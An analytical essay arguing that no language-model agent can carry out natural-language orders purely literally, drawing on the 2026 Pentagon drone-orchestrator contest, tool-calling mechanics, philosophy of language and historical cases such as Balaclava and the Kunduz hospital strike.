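# Why no language-model agent can be purely literal in following natural-language orders

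## What an order to a language-model agent is, and what "literal" is taken to mean

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can trigger actions such as moving a drone or running code. Armed forces want such agents because one person could direct many machines in ordinary language, without a pilot for each machine. Many people assume that a commander could tell such an agent to follow orders literally, which means acting on the words alone and leaving all interpretation to the commander. Whether an agent can do this depends on how much of an order's meaning its words determine, and on how the software turns a sentence into an action.

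### The Orchestrator challenge and its sample order

In January 2026 the US military offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes this as a software layer that translates a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic [touch] input into machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon drone-warfare body that launched the contest with the Unit and the US Navy. He said he wanted people to command "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus.

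The announcement does not mention language models, but companies that build them applied. OpenAI joined two defence firms that the Pentagon had selected to compete, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's submission succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

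On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced that it had "advanced" the programme. The announcement, as carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), named no winner and said the department would publish the results when the challenge ends. So there is no public record yet of how well any entrant's software handles an order.

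Some of the orders it has to handle are public, however. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quoted two from the guidance to industry. One, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", is a formation order for a staggered diagonal line. The other begins "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" and then adds an exception, "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Line Bravo would be a line someone has drawn on the map and given a code name.

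The Line Bravo order looks complete, and later sections test whether it is. An officer could say it over the radio and expect no questions. An orchestrator that is unsure of the order may not be able to ask about it anyway. Breaking Defense reported that, under the guidance, the software must work when its link to the operator is intermittent and may eventually have to run with no connection to the cloud.

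### From order to tool call

A language model only produces text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. To act on the world, the model has to produce a tool call, a structured command that ordinary software can run. The command names a function and gives the values to use with it.

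OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides the exchange into five steps. The developer's application sends the model a request along with a list of tools. The model returns a call to one of them. The application runs its own code with the values in that call, then sends the result back. Finally, the model answers in words or makes more calls. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the same division of labour for tools that a developer supplies. The model therefore only writes down what the drone should do, and a program carries that out.

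An order to a drone would take roughly this path. The model first receives a system prompt, the standing instructions written by a developer. The tool definitions are there too; OpenAI's software, for example, inserts them into the system message as text. Next come the situation data, such as positions, battery levels, sensor reports and the map with its named lines, and then the order. If the commander spoke the order, speech-recognition software has already reduced the sound to one transcription. All of this forms a single context, the sequence of tokens from which the model produces the name of a function and then its values, field by field. Other software checks the format and passes the command to the autopilot.

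Suppose the agent has a function for holding position. In answer to the opening words of the Line Bravo order, it might write this (the call is invented):

```
{
  "name": "hold_position",
  "arguments": {
    "vehicle_ids": ["uav-03", "uav-04"],
    "altitude_m": 120,
    "radius_m": 25,
    "power_mode": "economy",
    "camera": "on",
    "end_time": null
  }
}
```

The order determines the function name and, roughly, the power mode. The agent had to get the other values elsewhere. It chose the two drones that were already in the air and copied the altitude from their current height. It also needed a radius, because a fixed-wing drone must keep moving to stay up and so can "hold position" only by flying in circles of some size. The camera field must be either on or off, even though the commander didn't mention the camera. Leaving the camera on drains the battery, and turning it off leaves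 the drone unable to see.

Leaving such fields blank does not avoid the choice. In the strict mode that OpenAI recommends, every field is required, and a developer who wants an optional one has to allow the value null. If the stopping time is null, the drone follows whatever rule a programmer wrote for that case, perhaps "stay until the battery reaches 20 per cent". OpenAI also advises developers to use code, not the model, to fill in values that the application already knows. That is good engineering, but it moves some of the choices from the model to a programmer who may have made them a year earlier, for a different mission.

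Anthropic's guide gives a more everyday example, in which a user asks "What's the weather?" of a model whose weather tool requires a location. In the sample call, the model fills in New York and degrees Fahrenheit, though the user specified neither. According to the guide, Anthropic's Opus models are much more likely to ask for the missing location, while its Sonnet models might ask or might infer a reasonable value, but the company does not guarantee either behaviour.

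Asking is clearly better than guessing a city, but it works only if the model detects that something is missing and doesn't ask too often. If an agent asked about altitude, radius and camera every time somebody told it to hold position, the user would have to make the same choices as in the menus that Donovan wants to get rid of.

Some systems pass an order through several models. In February 2026, the American defence start-up Scout AI demonstrated its orchestrator, Fury. According to Scout AI (2026), Fury reads the documentation and tool definitions for each vehicle, writes a plan, submits it to the commander for approval and then gives each vehicle its task in natural language. TechSpot reported that in the demonstration, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) delegated the mission to models of around 10 billion on the vehicles, each of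 which issued its own sub-commands. One human instruction thus became several machine-written ones, each of which another model had to turn into action. The approval step lets the commander catch mistakes that show in the plan, but not mistakes in what the plan leaves to the smaller models.

### No stage that reads only the words

A machine could process an order in two stages, first working out what the sentence means from vocabulary and grammar, and only then looking at the map. Some older language interfaces worked roughly like that. A parser turned the sentence into a logical formula, and a separate program matched the formula against the world. An engineer could inspect the formula before the second program ran.

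An end-to-end model, a single network that goes from input text to output text, has no built-in stage of this kind. In each layer, the numbers that represent a token are computed partly from the tokens before it, so the system prompt and the tool definitions already affect how the model represents the word "hold" when it processes it. Something like a representation of the bare sentence may still form, but the design does not guarantee one or require the tool call to depend on it.

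A developer can add such a stage from outside, for instance by giving a separate model the sentence without the map or telemetry and having it write out what the words mean. People can check the resulting paraphrase, but a paraphrase of "hold position" will still contain no altitude, so a later step has to supply one.

An instruction in the system prompt to "follow orders literally" is, too, just more text in the context. It changes which tool calls are probable and may well make the agent more restrained, but the network has no literal mode to switch on. The agent must still work out what "literally" means in the case at hand.

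### Why people want a literal agent

A purely literal agent is appealing because its behaviour would depend only on the words of the order. A commander could know beforehand what an order would do, rehearse it, and expect the same result from the same words the next day. That would do much to meet Donovan's demand that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why".

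A purely literal agent would also make responsibility easier to assign. If it carried out an order to the letter and the result was a disaster, investigators would know whose words to examine. If the agent contributed something of its own, part of the decision seems to belong to something nobody can hold to account. Nichols (2026) writes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that an agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind.

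Commanders often know things that they do not explain, such as why a drone must stay where it is when a better vantage point lies 200 metres away. An agent that second-guesses an order, acting on its own theory of the purpose, can wreck a plan it cannot see. Human subordinates do this as well. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a field experiment by Shattuck. Battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of their intent, and company commanders wrote their own orders from these. Both then received reports of a changed situation. In one, the company could no longer complete its mission but could still serve the larger aim. In the other, it had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that only 17 of the 32 responses matched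 their intent, and on closer examination six of those 17 were not very good matches. How long two officers had worked together made no significant difference.

If trained officers in one army do little better than half, a commander might reasonably prefer a drone that doesn't try. But in some cases in the same experiment, the two officers disagreed about what key terms such as "delay" meant, and sticking to the wording would not have resolved the disagreement. Holder also reports a study by Winner and colleagues, who compared statements of intent that prescribed particular courses of action with statements that listed priorities, such as how to rank risk against cost. The statements of priorities led to better shared interpretation and adaptability. This is some evidence against the idea that people understand an order better the more it dictates their actions, though the study involved humans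 and provides no direct evidence about language models.

The distinction between translating and controlling in the Orchestrator challenge reflects the wish for a literal agent. The sources who spoke to Bloomberg said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or exercising targeting authority. *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, in The Decoder, reports that several defence officials want the same limit for generative AI in general. The limit is useful because a model with no authority over weapons can do less damage, but it does not make the translator literal. The invented call above is a translation in this sense, and producing it required deciding how high the drones fly and whether their cameras run.

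Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force writing in a personal capacity, rejects the ideal of a literal agent altogether. He argues that agents are subordinates, and that a commander should tell them the intent and let them act on it when communications fail. His experience comes from a hobby, running agents in his basement that look for underpriced computer hardware, and he concedes that it does not translate to combat. He also cites a June 2026 national security memorandum, which ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that such systems "respect the chain of command". In his view, respect requires the discretion to follow a rule or break it. That seems to read a lot into one verb, since an engineer could satisfy the memorandum with a system that simply accepts commands from the right people. His treatment of responsibility is stronger, because he gives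 his agents a great deal of latitude and still leaves every authority and risk with the commander who fielded them. A clear line of responsibility therefore depends on a rule about who answers for the agent's choices, and that rule can hold whether or not the agent reads its orders literally.

### The terms, and the claim

Holder's review sorts robot behaviours by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge they require, and it contrasts understanding an intent with "just following commands". Such a scale suggests that behaviours at the bottom require no interpretation, and people tend to picture the literal agent there. Separating the several meanings of "literal" helps show whether any agent could work that way.

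| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal content | What a sentence means by virtue of its words and grammar, before anyone adds anything from the situation or the speaker's purpose | "Can you see the bridge?" asks whether the hearer is able to see it |
| Speaker's meaning | What the speaker wants to get across by using the sentence | With the same question, an officer wants a report on the bridge |
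| Reference | The relation between an expression in the order and the thing it picks out | "The bridge" picks out the road bridge, not the railway bridge beside it |
| Scope | The part of the order that a word or phrase applies to | In "photograph the trucks and boats at the dock", "at the dock" may apply to the boats alone or to the trucks as well |
| Default | The value or behaviour assumed when the order does not specify one | "Take off" gives no height, so the drone climbs to its factory setting of 30 metres |
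| Commander's intent | The stated purpose and desired end state of an operation, meant to guide subordinates where instructions run out | "Keep the crossing open until the convoy is over" still guides a unit whose planned route is blocked |

People who ask for a literal agent usually have the first two rows in mind. They want it to act on literal content and ignore the speaker's meaning, or at least not to pursue the commander's intent. An agent might manage that, but even if it ignored the commander's goal entirely, it would still need to know which bridge, which trucks and how high.

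The thesis is that no language-model agent can carry out a natural-language order on its literal content alone. To get from the order to a tool call, the agent or the software around it must determine what the order refers to, what each part of it applies to, and what to assume where the order specifies nothing. The words never determine all of this. Interpretation here means settling on one reading (a complete way of understanding the order) and one action from those the words allow. It does not require deliberation. A drone with a fixed rule to take "the bridge" as the nearest bridge has interpreted the order. So has an agent that does nothing or sends back a question, because the words also allowed other responses.

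Put this way, the thesis is compatible with much of what people want from literal agents. The drone with the nearest-bridge rule is perfectly predictable. Some readings are far better than others, and an agent can be very good at finding the better ones. The claim is only that a reading is selected and that the words of the order don't determine which one.

The hardest case for the thesis is an order that specifies every field, such as "these two drones, 120 metres, a radius of 25, camera on, until 18:00". Such an order is almost a tool call in English. A commander who had to talk like that would be programming again, though formal order templates are meant to make this bearable. Even here, somebody has to know whether the 120 metres are measured from the ground or from sea level, and which time zone 18:00 refers to.

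## Whether the meaning of words alone can settle what to do

A commander who forgets to give a time zone has left a gap that a more careful commander would fill. If every gap were of that kind, good drafting could eventually produce an order that needs no interpretation. The case against the literal agent therefore has to be general. It has four premises:

1. The words of an order fix at most a condition that an action must meet.
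2. What counts as meeting the condition depends on background assumptions, which people take for granted and do not state.
3. Many different actions meet the condition.
4. An agent performs one particular action.

It follows that something besides the words selects the action.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are enough for this conclusion. If the words only set a test that many actions pass, they cannot single out one action. Premise 2 adds a separate difficulty, since the words may not even settle which actions pass. Philosophers dispute premise 2 more than the others, so it matters that the conclusion does not depend on it.

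### The condition that an order sets

Most theories of meaning start from statements. On the usual view, a sentence's meaning determines its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Words such as "I" complicate this only slightly, since "I am English" is true if the speaker is English. Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, calls this the Determination View and says that analytic philosophers of his day largely did not question it.

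An order is neither true nor false, so something other than truth conditions must give its meaning. Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, describes a solution by two earlier philosophers, Dubislav and Jørgensen. They paired each order with the statement that describes the world once someone has carried it out, so that "Post the letter!" goes with "The letter is posted". Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, instead defines the meaning of an imperative by the actions that comply with it or contravene it.

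Either way, the meaning of an order sorts outcomes or actions into those that pass and those that fail, and that is the whole of premise 1. The test can be very strict. If a commander tells a drone to climb as high as it can, only one height passes, but a fast climb and a slow climb to that height can both pass.

### Searle's hamburger, and two ways to cut

Premise 2 comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued in *Literal Meaning* (1978) that the literal meaning of a sentence generally applies only against a set of background assumptions. In one of his examples, a restaurant customer orders a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard but not much relish. The hamburger arrives inside a cubic yard of plastic so hard that the customer would need a jackhammer to reach it. In another version, the hamburger is a mile wide, and the staff deliver it by smashing down a wall of the restaurant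 and sliding the edge in.

The kitchen met every specification, but Searle was inclined to say that nobody had obeyed the order. The customer hadn't mentioned plastic or width because nobody ordering lunch thinks of them. The customer wasn't hinting or speaking figuratively. The cooks need not have been exploiting the wording out of spite, since cooks who knew nothing about restaurants could make the same mistake in good faith.

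Searle's *The Background of Meaning* (1980) considers two orders, to cut the grass and to cut the cake. In a passage that Recanati quotes, Searle imagines attacking the grass with a knife and driving a lawnmower across the cake, and says he would have obeyed neither order. "Cut" has the same meaning in both orders, rather than two meanings like "bank", and people's knowledge of lawns and cakes determines what counts as cutting each one.

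The same action can follow an order in one setting and violate it in another. On a farm that sells strips of turf, a worker told to "cut the grass" might have to slice it, and mowing it would be a mistake. A fixed-wing drone told to "hold position" can comply by flying a circle 50 metres across, but a quadcopter that flies the same circle has failed to hold position.

This is a different problem from ambiguity, which people more often blame for misunderstood orders. *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems* (Howe and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the example "Eliminate the target with a bomb", which could mean using a bomb or eliminating someone carrying one. The paper models a conversation as a chain that moves between an ambiguous state and an unambiguous one, with each utterance as a step. If every step has some chance of introducing an ambiguity, a conversation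 that never ends will become ambiguous with probability 1.

However, the model allows any finite conversation to stay clear throughout. If each utterance has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a clear conversation clear, a hundred utterances in a row would all be clear about 37 per cent of the time, and a single order would be clear 99 times out of 100. The result therefore gives little reason to think that any particular order needs interpretation. Searle's examples give a stronger reason, because they apply to orders that contain no ambiguity.

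### Writing the assumptions down

A commander might respond by writing the assumptions into the order. In his early work, Searle himself held that whatever a speaker can mean, the speaker can say. The philosopher Jerrold Katz similarly held that anything a speaker means by a sentence in some context can be expressed by another sentence that has that meaning without any context. Katz thought that people rely on context mainly to be brief. If he was right, a patient enough commander could write an order that needed no background.

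Recanati finds two reasons in Searle's later examples why even a patient commander could not spell out everything an order assumes. Every utterance relies on an indefinite number of assumptions, so the commander would never finish the list. Each addition also needs background of its own. If the customer adds "and don't encase it in anything", the kitchen has to decide whether a bun counts.

Searle denied that his later view conflicted with his earlier principle. Recanati considers a reading that would reconcile them. On this reading, a speaker can always say directly what she would otherwise only imply, but even her direct words depend on a background. He rejects this as what Searle originally meant, because the early Searle also treated vagueness and incompleteness as inessential to communication.

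Recanati also cites an older example from the logician Arthur Prior, who argued that "Thank goodness that's over" conveys something that would be lost if a date replaced the tense. An order to stop now is similar, because replacing "now" with "at 14:07" helps only a drone that can tell when it is 14:07.

Customers still usually get edible hamburgers because cooks share their background, and a current language model shares much of it too. A household agent asked to cut the grass will presumably start the mower, because its training text contains so much about lawns. This knowledge makes Searle's disasters unlikely, but it comes from the training, since the word "cut" is equally compatible with a knife. It may also be less complete for military orders, because the training text will contain far more about lawns than about what a particular squadron expects when it tells a drone to hold.

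### The many ways to post a letter

Even if a commander and an agent share the whole background and agree on which actions would count as obeying an order, there will still be many such actions. Someone told to post a letter can walk or cycle to any of several postboxes at any time before the last collection.

Trying to narrow down an order by using logic to derive more exact ones from it can go badly wrong, as the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross showed in 1941. If the letter is posted, then it is also true that the letter is posted or burned, because an "or" statement is true when either part is. By Dubislav and Jørgensen's method, "Post the letter!" therefore implies "Post the letter or burn it!" A person who burns the letter then satisfies an order that follows from the one they received. Hansen observes that once a single order exists, even the worst behaviour satisfies an infinite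 number of orders derived from it.

The same thing happens in deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Write OA for "it ought to be that A". Standard systems contain the rule that if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB. Since A implies "A or B", the rule gives

OA → O(A ∨ B)

Philosophers have never agreed on how much this matters. Georg Henrik von Wright, whom many regard as the founder of the subject, first called the result odd and later "not in the least paradoxical". Aloni and Ciardelli (2011), in *A Semantics for Imperatives*, reject the inference for orders because people naturally hear "Post this letter or burn it!" as offering a choice, and the original order offered none. Hansen describes how to make the formula harmless by reading OA as stating that A is necessary for meeting all the demands in force. Posting the letter or burning it is necessary, since anyone who posts the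 letter does one or the other, but it isn't sufficient.

Hansen's reading suggests that an agent must not treat something that follows from an order as if it were the whole order. A related puzzle, which Hansen credits to Ota Weinberger, shows why. Suppose someone ought to leave the window closed and play the piano. It seems to follow that they ought to play the piano, but playing it with the window open might be forbidden. In the Line Bravo order, an agent that followed "conserve battery" without "hold position" could land the drone and switch it off.

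Theories that avoid Ross's paradox have other problems. In *Compliance and Conjunction*, Elgin calls Fine's solution to the paradox elegant but argues that his system mishandles orders joined by "and". So there is still no settled theory of which actions comply with an order as simple as "do this and that".

Even a perfect theory of what orders imply would not determine which postbox an agent should use. Inference can remove detail from an order, as when "post the letter at the corner before noon" implies "post the letter". But an agent told only to "post the letter" has to decide when and where to post it, and the order does not imply any particular time or place.

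Premise 3 does seem to fail for an agent with very few options. Suppose a drone's software accepts only two commands, "hold" and "return", with no values to fill in. If someone orders it to come back, only one tool call complies, so the agent has nothing left to choose once it has matched the words to the command. But the drone has to fly back at some speed and height, which a programmer has set, and whoever wrote the menu has ruled out every other way of coming back. These people made the selection, rather than the model or the words of the order.

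### If the minimalists are right

Many philosophers think Searle drew the wrong lesson from his examples. Semantic minimalists, among them Emma Borg, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, hold that sentences do have a literal content that depends very little on context. Sarah Fisher, in *Synthese*, quotes Borg's definition, on which the literal meaning of a sentence is complete and depends only on its words and their grammatical arrangement. *Semantics and the Place of Psychological Evidence* adds the qualifications that context may contribute where a standardly context-sensitive element such as "I", "that" or a tense requires it, and that the content of a sentence differs from the content of what someone does by uttering it.

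A minimalist can therefore say that the kitchen obeyed the order, because it supplied a hamburger that met the specification. The customer can still legitimately complain about everything else. Likewise, a man who runs over a cake with a lawnmower has cut the cake, even if he has cut it badly. Searle's feeling that nobody obeyed would then be a reaction to what the customer obviously wanted, and would not be evidence about what the words mean.

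Contextualists reply that the words have no complete content until someone uses them for a purpose. Recanati, who traces the position to Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin, holds that truth conditions belong to a speaker's meaningful act, not to a sentence on its own. Charles Travis, another contextualist, describes a woman who paints the russet leaves of her maple green. When she then remarks that the leaves are green, she speaks truly. But if she says the same to a botanist who phones looking for green leaves to study their chemistry, she speaks falsely, even though the leaves and the words haven't changed.

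The minimalists have a good point about responsibility. People hold one another to their words, in court as well as in conversation, and Borg argues in *What is it to be responsible for what you say* that this practice needs a literal meaning independent of context. Words do rule some things out, so a commander who ordered a drone to hold position cannot later claim to have told it to advance. Borg and Fisher point out in *Semantic content and utterance context* that anyone who calls a cow a horse has usually got something wrong. The speaker's liability is less clear in an example from Borg's paper on responsibility, where someone tells a visitor that the number 14 bus stops at the British Museum. The speaker may have vouched for today, or only for most days.

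If the minimalists are right, "hold position" has a complete literal content that any competent speaker can work out without looking at the map, and premise 2 is false. But premise 3 becomes easier to defend, because minimal content is very permissive. Borg calls its truth conditions "liberal", meaning that many quite different situations can satisfy them. If the mile-wide hamburger meets the order as well as the ordinary one does, the kitchen has more ways to comply than Searle thought, and an agent that went by literal content alone would have no reason to prefer the ordinary hamburger.

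The law offers a parallel. *Minimal Semantics and Legal Interpretation* (Skoczeń, 2015) compares three schools of legal interpretation, one focused on the lawmakers' intentions, one on the text and one on the law's purpose. In Skoczeń's view, all three start from what lawyers call literal meaning, which closely resembles Borg's liberal truth conditions. If so, lawyers can agree on the literal meaning of a statute and still disagree about what it requires.

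The literal condition in an order limits what the agent may do, but it does not determine which of the permitted actions the agent should take. A minimalist could still reply that the agent interprets the order only when it works out the condition, and merely executes it when it picks an action that complies. On this view, an agent that never did anything outside the literal condition would count as "literal", however it picked. That is a reasonable use of the word, and engineers could build towards it, but the commander wanted behaviour that depended only on the words. An agent that picked at random among the permitted actions would behave differently from one day to the next, and one that picked sensibly would rely on something other than the words. Even the "literal listener" in formal models of communication starts from prior assumptions about which situations are likely.

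Positions between minimalism and contextualism do not make a purely literal agent possible either. Even if the words and the context together always determine a single action, the agent is relying on more than the meaning of the words.

### Wittgenstein on obeying without interpreting

The argument so far relies on a picture in which something in between connects an order to an action. Wittgenstein (1953) distrusted that picture in *Philosophical Investigations*. In remark 431, an imagined speaker says that "there is a gulf between an order and its execution", which an act of understanding has to fill, and that the order itself is nothing but sounds or ink marks.

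In remark 433, Wittgenstein considers trying to close the gulf by adding more signs. Someone wants another person to raise an arm, and raises his own to make this clear. That seems unambiguous until one asks how the other person knows that he is supposed to copy the movement. The first man might then point from himself to the other and make encouraging gestures, but Wittgenstein writes that here it looks "as if the order were beginning to stammer", since the other person has to know what to do with those gestures as well.

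Wittgenstein's remarks up to this point seem to support the thesis, but he then rejects the idea that an interpretation must bridge the gulf. In remark 201 he takes up the paradox that every course of action can be made to agree with a rule, given a suitable interpretation. If so, every action could also be made to conflict with the rule, and there would be no such thing as obeying it. He concludes that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show it when they obey rules or go against them in actual cases. A walker follows a signpost because of training and the custom of using signposts. In remark 206 he says that obeying an order is similar, since people are trained to react to it in a particular way.

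In remark 213, Wittgenstein considers a view very close to the thesis. Someone objects that the start of a number series allows various interpretations, so a person who continues it must first have chosen one. Wittgenstein answers, "Not at all". He says that a doubt was possible in certain circumstances, but it does not follow that the person had one. A few remarks later he writes, "When I obey a rule, I do not choose".

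Part of this disagreement is about the word "interpretation". Wittgenstein wants to reserve it for replacing one expression of a rule with another. In that sense, a model that paraphrases an order before a second model acts on it has interpreted the order, but a drone agent that goes straight from "hold position" to a tool call has not. Both have interpreted their orders in the wider sense that the thesis relies on.

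His remarks do, however, rule out one version of the thesis, that an agent must always perform an inner act of interpreting before it can obey. The result of such an act would be one more sign, which would itself need interpreting, and so on without end. The thesis should claim only that the action depends on something besides the words. Wittgenstein's examples support this. Early in the book, a builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. Wittgenstein observes that teaching the assistant by pointing at slabs and repeating the word works only together with a particular training, and that with a different training the same pointing would have produced "a quite different understanding".

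A defender of the literal agent could reply that if custom is part of what words mean, then words settle more than Searle allowed, and "cut the grass" means "mow it" among people who own lawns. That is fair, and it makes the dispute over premise 2 partly about whether to count custom as meaning or as background. But the customs of English speakers still leave some choices open, such as whether a drone should circle at a radius of 25 metres or 40.

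The commander and the agent also have to share the custom. In remark 206, Wittgenstein imagines two people who react differently to the same order and the same training, and asks, "Which one is right?" People in one unit can correct each other over months of working together. A language model acquires its habits from text and from a company's further training, and those habits might differ slightly from the unit's without anyone noticing until the agent carries out an order in a way the commander didn't expect.

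### Whether "interpretation" still marks a difference

If every agent interprets every order, the word "interpret" may seem to have lost its use. Wittgenstein also offers a model for this complaint in remark 13, where he argues that "Every word in language signifies something" tells us nothing unless the speaker explains what distinction it is meant to draw. In remark 14, he imagines someone insisting that all tools serve to modify something. A hammer modifies the position of a nail, and a ruler, on this view, modifies our "knowledge of a thing's length". Wittgenstein asks whether anything would be gained by talking like this. One might ask the same about describing a drone that circles at 120 metres as "interpreting" its order.

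Some people propose that a commander can remove an agent's contribution by telling it to be literal, and the thesis is meant to deny this. Someone who relies on that proposal will not look for the choices that the agent or its programmers made. The complaint would be justified if the thesis were instead meant to sort agents into those that interpret and those that don't.

Orders also differ greatly in how much they leave open. Suppose a holding drone may fly at any of 11 heights, from 50 to 150 metres in steps of ten, and at any of four radii, with its camera on or off. "Hold position" then allows 88 different tool calls. Adding "at 120 metres" leaves only eight, while adding "with the camera off" instead leaves 44.

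Counting options is a poor guide to importance, though. The height removes more of them, but the camera may determine whether the drone notices a threat crossing Line Bravo. It is more useful to ask how much the permitted actions differ in ways the commander would care about. An order to photograph the boats at a dock permits thousands of slightly different flights, almost any of which would do. An order to "deal with" the boats might permit only three kinds of action, if the drone can photograph them, warn them off or sink them.

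Before a mission, an engineer can estimate how much an order leaves open by giving the order and the same map to several capable agents and comparing their tool calls. If the calls differ in ways that matter, the order leaves something important open. If the calls agree, that is weaker evidence that the order is complete, because agents trained on similar text may all fill the same gap in the same way, and the commander may have wanted something else.

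## Reference: which thing the order is about

Two agents can fly a drone at slightly different heights without anyone minding. But if one sends it to the road bridge and the other to the railway bridge, one of them has sent it to the wrong place. Which bridge the order is about is a question of reference. Semantic minimalism does little to help the literal agent here, because minimalists also accept that the situation determines what a word such as "that" refers to. Orders refer to things in several ways, and each depends on something different outside the words.

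### What each kind of expression relies on

Even names and labels, which look like the safest way to refer to something, depend on information outside the order. The words "Line Bravo" don't show where the line runs. To find it, the agent needs the overlay, a layer of lines and symbols that planners put on top of a map. If the drone loses its link at eleven and headquarters moves the line at noon, the drone will watch the old line. A neighbouring unit may also have a Line Bravo. The label works well as long as the commander and the agent have the same version of the same overlay, which careful wording or reading can't guarantee.

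A description such as "the building with the arches" gives the agent a test to apply but not the area to apply it in. The word "the" suggests that exactly one building fits, but there may be one in the street and six in the town. The viewpoint matters too, because a drone directly overhead sees roofs and may miss arches in the walls. Commanders can also misdescribe the target. If the commander mistook a row of rounded windows for arches, the agent has to choose between the building that fits the words and the one the commander probably meant. An engineer could tell the agent always to choose the one that fits, which would be literal in a useful sense, but the agent would still need a search area, which the description doesn't give.

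What pointing expressions such as "that ridge" or "there" refer to depends on where the speaker is and what they are looking at or pointing to. Radio speech conveys little of this. The Orchestrator challenge calls for touch input as well as speech, so a commander might touch the map while saying "there". On a 1:50,000 map, a fingertip one centimetre wide covers 500 metres of ground, and the software has to choose which feature under it the commander means.

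What a pronoun refers to depends on what people have already said. In "when the truck reaches the bridge, photograph it", "it" could grammatically refer to the truck or the bridge. An agent can usually guess well from the earlier conversation and from what seems worth photographing, but neither is in the sentence.

Category words work differently because the speaker may have no particular object in mind. When the Line Bravo order mentions "a threat", the agent needs a criterion for what counts as one. An armed truck presumably counts. An unarmed drone with a camera might, and a fishing boat probably doesn't until someone on board raises a rifle. The criterion also has to specify whether the threat is to the drones, to the unit behind them or to a nearby village. If the software scores each object from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be hostile, somebody has to choose the score at which an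 object counts as a threat. Two agents with the same map and sensor data could therefore disagree about whether a threat had crossed the line.

### Balaclava: the only guns in sight

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, the British commander Lord Raglan ordered his cavalry to advance rapidly to the front and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns", according to the text reproduced by the National Army Museum. Raglan meant British 12-pounders in earthworks that the Russians had captured. According to History Revealed's *The Charge of the Light Brigade*, he assumed the Russians were about to withdraw and take these guns with them.

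Raglan was on the hills. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, was on the plain below. According to The Victorian Web, he could see neither the earthworks nor anyone carrying guns away. The only guns he could see belonged to a Russian battery at the other end of the North Valley, near a large body of Russian cavalry. Captain Louis Nolan, who delivered the order, made a flamboyant gesture that seemed to point at this battery. Lucan decided the order meant this battery and passed it to Lord Cardigan, whose Light Brigade charged down the valley. Of about 670 men, roughly 110 died and 160 were wounded.

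The gesture could have shown which guns the order meant, but it seems to have resolved Lucan's doubt by leading him to choose the wrong ones. He had to interpret the gesture as well as the words, just as somebody has to interpret the raised arm in Wittgenstein's example.

Writing "the captured British guns" in the order would have ruled out the Russian battery, but it would not have shown Lucan where the right guns were. "Carrying away" was already a clue, since a commander seldom worries about an enemy removing its own guns. The Victorian Web also faults Lucan for not trying to find out what was happening beyond the ridges that blocked his view.

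A literal agent in Lucan's position could have followed either of two rules. If it took "the guns" to mean the guns within range of its sensors, it would have made the same charge. If it took them to mean guns that the enemy was already removing, it would have found none and stayed where it was. Both rules could be called literal, and the order doesn't specify which to use. An orchestrator with a drone above the hills might have shared Raglan's view, which would have helped, but it would then have seen two sets of guns and had to decide which set he meant.

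### Kunduz: a description and an open field

Early on 3 October 2015, a US aircraft fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, while its crew believed they were attacking a building held by insurgents. Campbell (2015), then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, set out the official findings in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*.

Afghan special forces planned to clear a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security, the country's intelligence service, and asked for American air support. The US ground commander was at a police compound, where he could see neither the headquarters nor the hospital, which belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). The aircraft, an AC-130 gunship, had taken off 69 minutes early for a different emergency, without the usual briefing or the list of sites it must not strike. In flight, an electronic failure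 left it unable to send video or exchange electronic messages. Near Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles away.

The American controller on the ground gave the crew the correct coordinates of the headquarters, but the aircraft was too far away for its sensors to be accurate, and the coordinates led the crew to an open field more than 300 metres from the target. The crew then asked for a physical description, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of training slides. The crew did not know that the controller could not see the target and was relaying what the Afghan force told him. They looked for a match and settled on the nearest large building, the hospital. The Department concedes in the slides that the description could have fitted many buildings in Kunduz.

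Several later events could have corrected the mistake. When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the coordinates lined up with the right building, but the crew had fixed on the description and did not rely on them. They watched the hospital for more than an hour and saw nobody who appeared to be armed. When they asked the controller to verify the target, he answered only "affirmative", though he could not see which building they were looking at. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice the match.

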